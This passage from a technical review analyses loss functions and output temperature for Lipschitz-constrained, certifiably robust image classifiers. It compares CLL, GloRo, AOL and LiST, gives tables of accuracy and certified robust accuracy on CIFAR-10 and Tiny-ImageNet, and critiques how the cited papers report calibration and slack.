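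Under CLL, the user sets this constant before training. It depends only logarithmically on p, although Losch and colleagues describe it as inversely proportional to p. At ε = 0.5, cutting p from 0.1 to 0.001 raises 1/σ from 5.9 to 15.2. Doubling ε at a fixed p halves 1/σ.

The parameter p is called the slack because it controls how lightly the loss penalizes points on the wrong side of the margin. The next table gives the size of the gradient with respect to r in the two-class form, as a share of its maximum of 1/σ, for inputs at five radii. A negative radius means the input is misclassified.

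| p | ε/σ | r = −ε | r = 0 | r = ε | r = 2ε | r = 3ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

With p = 0.01, the loss behaves much like a hinge loss. With p = 0.8, the gradient for a misclassified input is only about twice as large as for an input that already has three times the target radius. Because easy inputs are numerous, training then widens their margins even when this leaves some hard inputs misclassified, which makes the decision boundary smoother.

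Losch and colleagues explain the smoothness through complexity. They cite an older theorem that bounds the complexity of the functions a two-layer network can represent, with a bound proportional to the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. They extend the idea to the classifier and loss together, and acknowledge that the theory gives only an upper bound. The smoothness of the boundary depends on ε/σ, the width of the margin relative to the width of the logistic function. It can't depend on K alone, because rescaling the last layer changes K without changing any decision. For a loss with a fixed softmax, the corresponding quantity is K·ε, which is why a small K is harmful there.

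### The two-moons experiments

Losch and colleagues trained the two-moons networks, which had seven layers and MaxMin activations, on 2,000 points for four target widths. For CLL, they lowered p from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² during training, which sped up convergence. The constants are 1/σ for CLL and the learned K for GloRo. Losch's doctoral thesis, *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (2024), reports the same results.

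| Target width 2ε | CRA, CLL | CRA, GloRo | Constant, CLL | Constant, GloRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 352.9 | 145.0 |
| 0.3 (the true gap) | 100.0% | 96.5% | 235.3 | 12.8 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 92.9% | 176.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 80.1% | 141.2 | 4.0 |

GloRo does as well as CLL while the target is easy. Once the target equals the gap, its K drops by a factor of eleven, and at a width of 0.5 its boundary is close to a straight line. Perfect CRA is probably out of reach in the last two rows for any classifier, because points of different classes can lie only 0.3 apart. (The constants for CLL correspond to a p of about 10⁻¹⁵. The stated 10⁻¹² would give 189 at the true gap.)

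The two losses differ in more than slack, so these results alone do not isolate its effect. A second experiment comes closer to doing so because it varies only p at the true gap.

| p | 1/σ | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 90.2% |
| 0.25 | 13.0 | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | 35.3 | 99.7% |
| 0.0001 | 66.0 | 99.9% |

At p = 0.25, CLL has almost the same constant as GloRo, and Losch and colleagues describe the two results as very similar, with points left inside the margin in both. CLL's CRA is still 2.3 points higher, so slack seems to account for only part of GloRo's shortfall at the true gap.

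Losch and colleagues also trained hard-constrained SOC networks with certificate regularization, at three depths and three regularization strengths. None reached a CRA of 90%. The best had 25 layers and no regularization, at 87.5%, and CRA fell at every depth as regularization got stronger. They attribute this to the networks' low Lipschitz constant, which is 2.0 with a normalized last layer. The softmax temperature of 1 is a more likely cause, as in other 1-Lipschitz networks. At that temperature and with K = 2.0, a certified radius of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of only 0.57.

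The two moons dataset is unusually well suited to low slack. Its classes do not overlap, and a perfect classifier exists at the chosen radius, so training does not have to sacrifice accuracy at that radius on some points to gain it on others.

### Choosing slack and margin on images

On CIFAR-10 the best amount of slack is far greater. Losch and colleagues trained 4C3F, a small network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, at ε = 0.15 with p between 0.01 and 0.8. As p increased, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80% to 68%, while CRA at 36/255 rose to a peak of 61.9% at p = 0.4 and then fell. The constant 1/σ at the peak is 9.2, compared with 235 for the perfect two-moons classifier.

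So the claim that less slack improves both accuracy and CRA holds on CIFAR-10 only from p = 0.8 down to about 0.4. Below that, less slack raises ordinary accuracy but lowers CRA. A large constant also doesn't seem to be the main source of CLL's advantage here, since GloRo had a K of 7.4 on the same network, not far below 9.2, and a CRA of 59.6%.

A user can also change the offset and keep σ fixed. Losch and colleagues tried eleven offsets between 0.1 and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Raising the offset from 0.15 to 0.2 increased CRA from 61.4% to 62.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points. The best p gave about the same CRA, so the two adjustments may be largely interchangeable.

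CLL's advantage over GloRo persists at larger radii but stays small. When Losch and colleagues trained and tested 4C3F at the same ε, CLL led by 1.8 percentage points at ε = 0.15 (60.6% against 58.8%), by 1.3 at 1.0 and by 0.5 at 1.25. They report these gains as relative improvements of 3% to 6.3%, which makes them look larger.

The joint effect of ε and p is clearest on Tiny-ImageNet, where they trained 8C2F, a network with eight convolutional and two fully connected layers, with five values of each. Moving from ε = 0.5 and p = 0.05 to ε = 0.75 and p = 0.005 raises accuracy from 37.1% to 37.5% and CRA at 36/255 from 25.7% to 26.0%, with no change at 108/255. They conclude that a larger margin with less slack can be better overall. The gain is too small to support that conclusion, because they trained each combination only once, and CRA at 36/255 had a standard deviation of 0.3 points when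 they repeated one of these settings with nine random seeds.

In the same results, settings with nearly the same 1/σ give nearly the same outcome, even when ε and p differ widely.

| 1/σ | ε | p | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 44.2% | 21.8% | 4.2% |
| 24.0 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 43.4% | 23.2% | 6.5% |
| 11.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 40.3% | 25.2% | 8.7% |
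| 12.0 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 39.5% | 25.5% | 10.4% |
| 7.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 37.1% | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 37.2% | 25.9% | 12.0% |
| 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36.2% | 25.9% | 12.8% |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 35.5% | 26.0% | 12.9% |

At the two higher values of 1/σ, the larger ε slightly lowers accuracy and improves CRA. At the two lower values, the rows within each pair are almost indistinguishable. A search over all 25 combinations would therefore produce mostly near-duplicate results. It makes more sense to fix ε at around 0.5, vary p to find the right 1/σ, and only then try a different ε.

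CRA at 36/255 is of little use in that search, because it stays between 24.1% and 26.0% for every combination with ε of 0.5 or more. Over the same combinations, ordinary accuracy ranges from 30.4% to 40.7%, and CRA at 108/255 from 9.4% to 14.8%. If only the smallest radius matters, a setting near the high-accuracy end is the better choice, such as ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, which gave 39.7% accuracy and a CRA of 25.9%.

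Unlike GloRo, CLL needs no schedule for ε, but Losch and colleagues did use another schedule on Tiny-ImageNet. They multiplied K in the denominator by a factor that rose from 0.01 to 1 during training, which initially made every score in the loss a hundred times larger. They used no such factor on CIFAR-10, where CRA rose faster and more steadily than with GloRo when both losses had a fixed ε.

### The penalty on K

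The main term of CLL depends on the scores only through f/K, so it does not control the size of K. Training still tends to increase K. If scaling the last layer's weights and biases by the same factor does not change the loss, the gradient with respect to these parameters is orthogonal to the vector they form, so a plain gradient step always lengthens that vector. The penalty λ·K² limits this growth.

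The exact value of λ matters little within a wide range. Losch and colleagues varied it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹ on CIFAR-10. As λ fell, K rose steeply from around a hundred to around a million, but CRA stayed roughly level over six orders of magnitude of λ. The paper's main text gives the usable range as 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³. The supplement ends it at 10⁻⁴ and reports a substantial drop from 10⁻³ upward, so 10⁻⁴ is the safer limit for a soft-constrained network. For these networks, Losch and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁵ on Tiny-ImageNet.

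The hard-constrained networks mostly used a penalty weight of 10⁻³. CLL needs the penalty for these networks too because their last layer was unconstrained, so K could vary even when every earlier layer had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The insensitivity to λ is good evidence that a large K does no harm in itself. The CIFAR-10 network with a K of 709 is further evidence, since its CRA was only 0.1 points lower than that of a similar network trained with the same settings, which ended with a K of 72.

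CRA also drops when λ is 10⁻¹¹ or smaller. Losch and colleagues have no explanation and leave the question to future work. Very large weights may slow training because the Adam optimizer takes steps of roughly constant size, which change a large weight by a smaller fraction than a small one. If so, a higher learning rate should partly restore the CRA, but they do not report such a test. Numerical precision could also play a part.

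### A temperature has no effect in GloRo

CLL's σ looks like a softmax temperature, so Losch and colleagues tested whether GloRo with a well-chosen temperature would do just as well. On CIFAR-10, they multiplied the scores in the GloRo loss by a factor s. For every s from 0.5 to 2, the Lipschitz constant of the scaled scores was 7.4, and accuracy and CRA hardly changed.

A soft-constrained network can undo the temperature factor s by rescaling its scores. Training halved K from 7.4 to 3.7 at s = 2 and doubled it to 14.8 at s = 0.5, so the softmax received the same values each time. GloRo's extra score scales with K, so the loss has the same minimum with or without the factor. Tuning GloRo's temperature is therefore wasted effort when the network's last layer is free. The network cannot compensate this way in CLL, because rescaling the scores leaves f/K unchanged.

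The last layer of a hard-constrained network has a fixed norm, so the network cannot compensate either, and an ordinary temperature is effective. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes an object detector built from Lipschitz-constrained layers, uses a temperature in its classification loss to trade accuracy against robustness. When K is fixed, CLL reduces to an offset and a temperature, much like the AOL loss.

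### What "calibrated" means in the name

"Calibrated" refers to the logistic function, whose value at the edge of the margin is chosen by the user. With ε = 0.5, p = 0.01 and two classes, any prediction with a certified radius of 0.5 gets a probability of 0.995 once training is over and the offset is gone, even if such predictions are right only 60% of the time. Recomputing σ with p = 0.1 would lower the probability to 0.95 for the same network and input.

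σ and p do not affect the certificate, which Losch and colleagues compute from the scores and K alone. The probability is the certified radius on another scale, and their experiments do not compare this probability with how often the predictions are right. Statisticians use "calibration" to mean that comparison, as does *LiST* (2026), a method for training Lipschitz networks.

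## Setting the output scale so that predicted probabilities are reliable

Training cannot change the scale of the scores in a hard-constrained network, so the user has to choose it. During training, the scale determines the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. After training, it determines whether predictions with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

### One setting under several names

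Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by a temperature t gives a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1/t, so choosing t is equivalent to choosing L. The published AOL temperature of 1/4 corresponds to L = 4. Dividing the offset by t as well changes AOL's √2 to about 5.7 on the scores of the network with L = 4.

Béthune and colleagues write the temperature as a factor τ that multiplies the scores. Their τ therefore equals L, and a high τ means a low temperature in the AOL convention. The value of τ also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Some of their experiments use pixel values from 0 to 1. Others use values from 0 to 256, where a τ of 1 has the same effect as a τ of 256 on the 0 to 1 scale.

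In code, the Lipschitz constant L is usually spread over the layers. For example, the library of Lipschitz layers from DEEL, a French research programme, gives each of n layers a constant equal to the n-th root of the L that the user requests.

### How the temperature trades accuracy for robustness

Béthune and colleagues, who blame the default temperature for part of the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks, work out what the loss rewards at both extremes of τ. For two classes and a single score f(x), with label y equal to 1 or −1, the cross-entropy at a small τ is approximately

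ln 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2.

In a 1-Lipschitz network, y·f(x) is the certified radius, counted as negative when the prediction is wrong. Minimising the loss at a very small τ therefore maximises the average signed radius, and a few large radii can outweigh many small errors. The resulting classifier can provably be wrong almost half the time even when the two classes do not overlap. As τ grows, the minimiser approaches the highest accuracy possible on the training data, but the risk of overfitting increases.

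Their measurements on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. They used a small network and no data augmentation, so the trend is more informative than the absolute values.

| τ (equal to L) | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
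| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The best τ falls from 2 to 0.5 as the test radius grows. Brau and colleagues describe the same trade-off in the AOL convention, where a larger temperature improves CRA at large radii and lowers ordinary accuracy. (The certified figures may be slightly low, because the multiclass certificate that Béthune and colleagues derive divides the margin by 2 instead of √2.)

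With augmentation and a well-chosen temperature, a Lipschitz-constrained network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This supports the argument that the default temperature was partly responsible for such networks' low accuracy, though ordinary networks score several points higher.

A single training run with a slowly changing τ could cover the whole trade-off, so finding the right τ may not require a separate run for each value. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Béthune and colleagues trained one network at τ = 1 and another at τ = 4, then moved both gradually to τ = 2. The two networks reached accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2% and agreed on 93.5% of the validation images, so the final τ seems to matter far more than the path to it. Their loss lacks the outer factor t of the AOL loss, so they had to halve the learning rate whenever they doubled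 τ.

### Calibration error and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated in the statistical sense if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a share p is correct. Confidence here means the probability given to the predicted class. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting predictions into bins by confidence:

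ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) · |acc_m − conf_m|.

Bin m holds n_m of the n predictions, acc_m is the fraction of the bin's predictions that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. One holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 80% are correct, and the other holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 65% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 · 0.10 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

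Small differences in ECE deserve little weight. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binned estimates are biased, depend heavily on the number of bins and can miss some kinds of miscalibration. A low ECE also doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that gives every class a probability of 10% on a balanced ten-class test set has an ECE of zero.

Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for any dataset, if training drives the cross-entropy of an unconstrained network to zero, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit and its probabilities on the training data approach 0 or 1. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores of a trained network by one number T, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on labelled data kept out of training. Choosing T took Guo and colleagues a fraction of a second, and on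 a 110-layer residual network temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is convex in 1/T, which makes the fit easy. At the minimum, the average cross-entropy on the held-out labels equals the average entropy of the network's predicted probabilities. Matching these two averages usually lowers the ECE but does not guarantee that every bin is calibrated.

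### Why rescaling afterwards leaves the certificates alone

Temperature scaling divides both the margin and L by T, so every certified radius stays the same. In the earlier two-class example, with L = 1 and a margin of 0.7, the predicted probability is 0.67. If predictions like this one are right 90% of the time, the margin should be ln 9, or about 2.20, which requires T = 0.32. L then rises to 3.14, and the radius is still 0.495.

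This works for a network trained with any of the losses described so far, if the offset is removed first. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a prediction. A linear correction that mixes the scores of different classes can change both the predicted class and the Lipschitz constants, so the old certificates would no longer apply to its output.

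Changing L during training, by contrast, changes the loss gradient at a given certified radius. With two classes and an input certified at exactly 36/255, the gradient of plain cross-entropy with respect to each logit has magnitude 0.45 when L = 1, 0.31 when L = 4 and 0.001 when L = 34.7. At the largest L, most of the gradient therefore comes from inputs that are misclassified or close to the decision boundary.

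### LiST: using calibration to choose L

*LiST* (Lipschitz Scaling Training), published in July 2026, uses temperature scaling to choose L. The method sets aside 10% of the training images and starts from L = 1. After each pass through the remaining images, it fits T on the held-out ones and replaces L with L/T. L therefore falls when the network is overconfident (T > 1) and rises when it is underconfident (T < 1).

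Apart from the effect of biases inside the network, the division is ordinary temperature scaling and changes no certificates. The certificates change during the next pass, when the network trains at the new scale and its confidence drifts again. The search ends when another pass no longer moves T away from 1. In practice, it stops once L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 passes, which takes about 2,200 passes on CIFAR-10. The method then freezes L and trains for another 100 passes on all the images, including the held-out ones.

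L rises steeply at first because an untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly, then falls as the network becomes overconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to final values of about 34.7, within 3% of each other.

Training once at L = 1, fitting T and retraining at L = 1/T gives far too small an L. The best scale for a trained 1-Lipschitz network was only about 1.85, because that network is right 63% of the time, which warrants only modest confidence. Training at a larger L makes the network more accurate, which justifies more confidence and so an even larger L.

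The next table compares LiST with networks trained at a fixed L for about as many passes. All are residual networks with 18 layers, and the figures are averages over three runs. Accuracy under attack is measured with changes of up to 0.5, more than three times the radius used for CRA.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
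| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | too low | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | too low | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 3.2% | too low | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | too high | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | too high | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.6% | 0.79% | about right | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | about right | 53.0% | 63.1% |

Accuracy rises with L, while CRA peaks near L = 4 and then falls sharply. Part of this drop comes from the bound rather than the network. At L = 128, about a third of the test images withstand the attack at 0.5, yet the certificate covers fewer than 1% at 36/255. The residual blocks may contribute to this gap, because each one averages a two-layer branch with a skip connection. If the skip connection is not scaled up along with the layers, the true product bound is lower than the stated L.

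With an offset of 0, LiST has the lowest calibration error in the comparison, but its CRA is almost 28 points below that of the network with L = 4. Its CRA is low because at L = 34.7, a prediction passes the test at 36/255 only if its margin is at least 6.9, which with ten classes means a confidence of at least 0.99. A calibrated network can be that confident only about images it almost always classifies correctly.

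Training with an offset of 3 makes the search end at a smaller L, because the wider margins it produces leave the network overconfident at a smaller L than before once the offset is removed. A smaller L also makes the same offset harder to satisfy, since an offset of 3 corresponds to a radius of 0.06 at L = 34.7 and 0.42 at L = 5. The resulting network has a slightly higher CRA and a slightly lower accuracy than the network with L = 4, so the two are at almost the same point of the trade-off.

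### Two figures for the same network

The CRA of the zero-offset network is uncertain. A second table in *LiST* gives 25.4% before the final 100 passes and 25.8% after them, instead of 34.5%. *LiST* doesn't explain the gap, which is about five times the standard deviation across the three runs.

The runs may have ended at different values of L. CRA falls by 16 points between L = 16 and L = 32, so an average L of about 27 would explain a CRA of 34.5%, and an L of about 40 would explain 25.5%. The signs of the calibration errors fit this guess, because the network in the second table is overconfident by 1.2 points and the networks in the first are not. However, the paper gives 34.7 as the final L in both places. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the zero-offset CRA is best read as between 25% and 35%.

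### What the balance point does and doesn't optimise

*LiST* presents the L at which T equals 1 as a principled compromise between accuracy and robustness, but its experiments with smaller training sets suggest a less favorable interpretation.

| Training images | Final L | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 34.7 | 86.9% | 25.8% |
| 25,000 | 27.1 | 83.7% | 30.1% |
| 10,000 | 15.7 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
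| 5,000 | 12.9 | 71.7% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 52.5% | 30.1% |

Removing four fifths of the data raises CRA by almost 12 points, though it would be odd to conclude that less data makes a classifier more robust. The paper attributes the smaller L to a simpler task, but overfitting is a more likely cause, since the task still has the same ten classes. With fewer images, the network becomes overconfident at a smaller L, and the search stops there. Béthune and colleagues likewise found that raising τ improves accuracy more when there is more training data. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, τ = 8 beat τ = 0.25 by 4 points of accuracy, and with all of them by 22. So the balance point depends on how much the network overfits, and it is close to the point with the best CRA only by coincidence. On CIFAR-100, the zero-offset network had a CRA of just 10.4%, whereas networks trained with EMMA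 or logit annealing exceed 35%.

Calibration doesn't require any particular L. The fixed-L networks in the comparison were not temperature-scaled after training. Fitting T to the network with L = 4 would probably remove most of its 13.5% calibration error, and its CRA would stay at 62.1%. Someone who wants both certificates and reliable probabilities can therefore choose L and the offset for the radius they care about, then fit T at the end.

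Unlike the simpler procedure, LiST needs no search over L for a given offset, and it returns the held-out images to training. The second benefit is small. Across three datasets, the final phase raised accuracy by at most 0.5 points and CRA by at most 0.6, and there was no control run with 100 extra passes on the original images alone. *LiST* argues that this phase cannot harm generalization because more data tightens a theoretical upper bound on the error, but the error itself can rise even when the bound tightens. Once all the labelled images are in the training set, none are left to check that T is still 1.

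The proof that a balance point exists also assumes that T changes continuously with L, which training does not guarantee. Under this assumption, T must equal 1 for some L, because it is below 1 when L is very small and above 1 when L is very large. The proof does not rule out several balance points, although the CIFAR-10 runs from different starting values reached only one. The final L depends on the architecture, the augmentation and the optimizer, so a value from one setup does not apply to another.

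The search for T can fail on easy datasets. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out images, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and dividing L by such a T would send L toward infinity. They suggest requiring T to be at least 1, but LiST needs values below 1 to raise L. Their other suggestion, slightly regularising the fit, would still work, as would using a larger held-out set on which the network makes some mistakes.

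## The two losses compared on the same architectures

When the Lipschitz constant K is fixed, the calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) and the AOL loss are the same function up to a constant factor. Any difference beyond that factor must come from networks where K changes during training or varies between pairs of classes. Losch and colleagues' 2023 tests fit this fairly well. CLL improved on losses that keep a softmax of fixed width, but it made almost no difference on a network originally trained with the AOL loss.

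### Converting one loss into the other

The multiclass CLL, as printed, is

ln(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^((2ε − r_i)/σ)), with r_i = (f_y − f_i)/K_yi.

If every pairwise constant K_yi equals the same K, multiplying the top and bottom of the exponent by K gives

ln(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^((2εK − (f_y − f_i))/(σK))).

The AOL loss, written the same way, is

t · ln(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^((u − (f_y − f_i))/t)).

The exponents are identical when

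u = 2εK and t = σK,

and the AOL loss is then t times the CLL. This factor changes the size of the gradient but not which network has the lowest loss. The penalty λK² is a constant in this case, so it has no effect on training.

Losch and colleagues call CLL a generalization of the AOL loss. They compare u to ε, but in the printed multiclass formula u corresponds to 2εK, so settings moved from one loss to the other can easily be off by a factor of two.

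If the last layer of a 1-Lipschitz network has perpendicular rows of length 1, K is √2 for every pair of classes. The published AOL settings, u = √2 and t = 1/4, then correspond to ε = 0.5 and σ ≈ 0.177. At the wrong edge of the margin, the calibrated logistic function is 1/(1 + e^(ε/σ)), or about 0.056. This tail probability equals p/2 in the convention that fits the published constants, so p is about 0.11. For the running example with scores of 3.0, 2.2 and 0.5, CLL at these settings is 2.54. The AOL loss at a target radius of 1 is a quarter of that, or 0.64.

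The slack depends only on the ratio of the offset u to the temperature t, because ε/σ = u/(2t). Prach and Lampert kept this ratio constant in their offset ablation, so they effectively varied CLL's ε from about 0.03 to 8 while the slack stayed fixed.

The next table converts other published settings in the same way. The last two columns show the equivalent offset and temperature for a network with K = √2, assuming that ε refers to pixel values between 0 and 1.

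| Setting | ε | Tail probability | Target radius 2ε | u | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL loss, published | 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Logit annealing with β = 0 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| CLL, 4C3F and 6C2F, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| CLL, LipConv-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| CLL, CPL-XL, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
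| CLL, CPL-XL, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 0.0005 | 2.0 | 2.83 | 0.19 |
| CLL, SLL-XL, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.000025 | 2.0 | 2.83 | 0.13 |
| CLL, SLL-XL, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 0.0015 | 2.0 | 2.83 | 0.22 |

Every CLL setting in the table corresponds to a temperature below the AOL loss's temperature of 1/4 and far below the usual softmax default of 1. The target radii vary much more, from 0.3 to 2.

The conversion fails when the pairwise constants differ, because the AOL loss applies one offset and one temperature to every rival class, whereas CLL in effect gives rival i an offset of 2εK_yi and a temperature of σK_yi. Suppose the last-layer rows have length 1 and can point in any direction. The CLL equivalent of the published AOL settings then has an offset of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.09 for a rival whose row is 0.5 away from the true class's row, and an offset of 2.0 and a temperature of 0.35 for a rival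 whose row points the opposite way.

### Why a temperature works only when K is fixed

The parameters affect the certificate through their ratios to K. The target radius is u/K, and t/K is the distance in input space over which the loss falls off around that radius. In a hard-constrained network, the user sets both ratios by choosing u and t.

In a soft-constrained network, the AOL loss controls neither ratio. One of the CLL networks below reached a K of 72, at which an offset of √2 would give a target radius of only 0.02.

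Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo tie the offset to K. This fixes the target radius but leaves t/K free, so training can undo a change in temperature, as it did in the GloRo experiment. CLL ties both the offset and the temperature to K.

*LiST* is an intermediate case. A separate rule sets L, so the weights cannot cancel the effect of the temperature, but unlike under CLL, the offset does not grow with L.

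### The 2023 tests

Losch and colleagues compared the losses on three small soft-constrained networks and three hard-constrained ones. They reused each method's published training code where they could and replaced the loss with CLL.

The soft-constrained networks are 4C3F, 6C2F and 8C2F; 6C2F, for example, has six convolutional and two fully connected layers. GloRo is the baseline for all three. LipConv-20 has 20 SOC layers, and its original loss uses certificate regularization. CPL-XL and SLL-XL are residual networks with 85 layers each. Losch and colleagues group the original CPL loss with losses that do not adjust to the scale of the scores, while SLL-XL already used the AOL loss.

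In the table, K is the largest constant for any pair of classes in the classifier alone, and "K with loss" also includes the scaling inside the loss. The paper gives a single constant for each baseline except SLL-XL. That constant appears in both columns because the two values are equal when the softmax temperature is 1.

| Network | Data | Loss | Accuracy | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 | K | K with loss | Tightness |
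|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6C2F | CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – | 15.8 | 15.8 | 70% |
| 6C2F | CIFAR-10 | CLL | 77.6% | 61.3% | 43.5% | 27.7% | 709.3 | 11.6 | 78% |
| 4C3F | CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77.4% | 59.6% | 40.8% | 24.8% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 71% |
| 4C3F | CIFAR-10 | CLL | 77.3% | 61.4% | 44.2% | 29.1% | 72.1 | 11.6 | 80% |
| 8C2F | Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 39.5% | 23.9% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 53% |
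| 8C2F | Tiny-ImageNet | CLL | 39.8% | 25.9% | 16.5% | 10.7% | 288.3 | 10.6 | 64% |
| LipConv-20 | CIFAR-10 | Original | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 86% |
| LipConv-20 | CIFAR-10 | CLL | 77.4% | 64.2% | 49.5% | 36.7% | 35.8 | 14.7 | 86% |
| LipConv-20 | CIFAR-100 | Original | 47.8% | 34.8% | 23.7% | 15.8% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 85% |
| LipConv-20 | CIFAR-100 | CLL | 48.2% | 35.1% | 25.3% | 18.3% | 45.4 | 9.2 | 84% |
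| LipConv-20 | Tiny-ImageNet | Original | 31.7% | 21.0% | 12.9% | 7.5% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 81% |
| LipConv-20 | Tiny-ImageNet | CLL | 32.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 15.5% | 4.9 | 11.6 | 84% |
| CPL-XL | CIFAR-10 | Original | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 78% |
| CPL-XL | CIFAR-10 | CLL | 78.8% | 65.9% | 51.6% | 38.1% | 34.6 | 11.8 | 80% |
| CPL-XL | CIFAR-100 | Original | 47.8% | 33.4% | 20.9% | 12.6% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 74% |
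| CPL-XL | CIFAR-100 | CLL | 47.9% | 36.3% | 28.1% | 21.5% | 42.0 | 7.6 | 79% |
| SLL-XL | CIFAR-10 | AOL | 73.3% | 65.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% | 1.4 | 6.7 | 88% |
| SLL-XL | CIFAR-10 | CLL | 73.0% | 65.5% | 57.8% | 51.0% | 59.4 | 10.6 | 88% |
| SLL-XL | CIFAR-100 | AOL | 46.5% | 36.5% | 29.0% | 23.3% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 81% |
| SLL-XL | CIFAR-100 | CLL | 46.9% | 36.6% | 29.0% | 23.4% | 1.3 | 6.5 | 80% |

The CLL figures are averages over nine random seeds, and most have standard deviations of 0.3 percentage points or less. The paper's main table gives an accuracy of 77.6% for 4C3F with CLL, which is above GloRo's, but the nine runs average 77.3%, which is slightly below it.

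The differences, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Network | Data | Accuracy | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6C2F | CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +2.9 | – | – |
| 4C3F | CIFAR-10 | −0.1 | +1.8 | +3.4 | +4.3 |
| 8C2F | Tiny-ImageNet | +0.3 | +2.0 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| LipConv-20 | CIFAR-10 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| LipConv-20 | CIFAR-100 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
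| LipConv-20 | Tiny-ImageNet | +0.9 | +5.0 | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| CPL-XL | CIFAR-10 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.6 | +5.1 |
| CPL-XL | CIFAR-100 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +7.2 | +8.9 |
| SLL-XL | CIFAR-10 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| SLL-XL | CIFAR-100 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Some of these gains differ from those printed in the paper. For LipConv-20 on Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, the printed gain is 3.5 points. The gain calculated from the absolute figures is 5.0 points, or 4.5 if the baseline is the 10-layer network, which did slightly better than the 20-layer one at that radius.

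### What explains the gains

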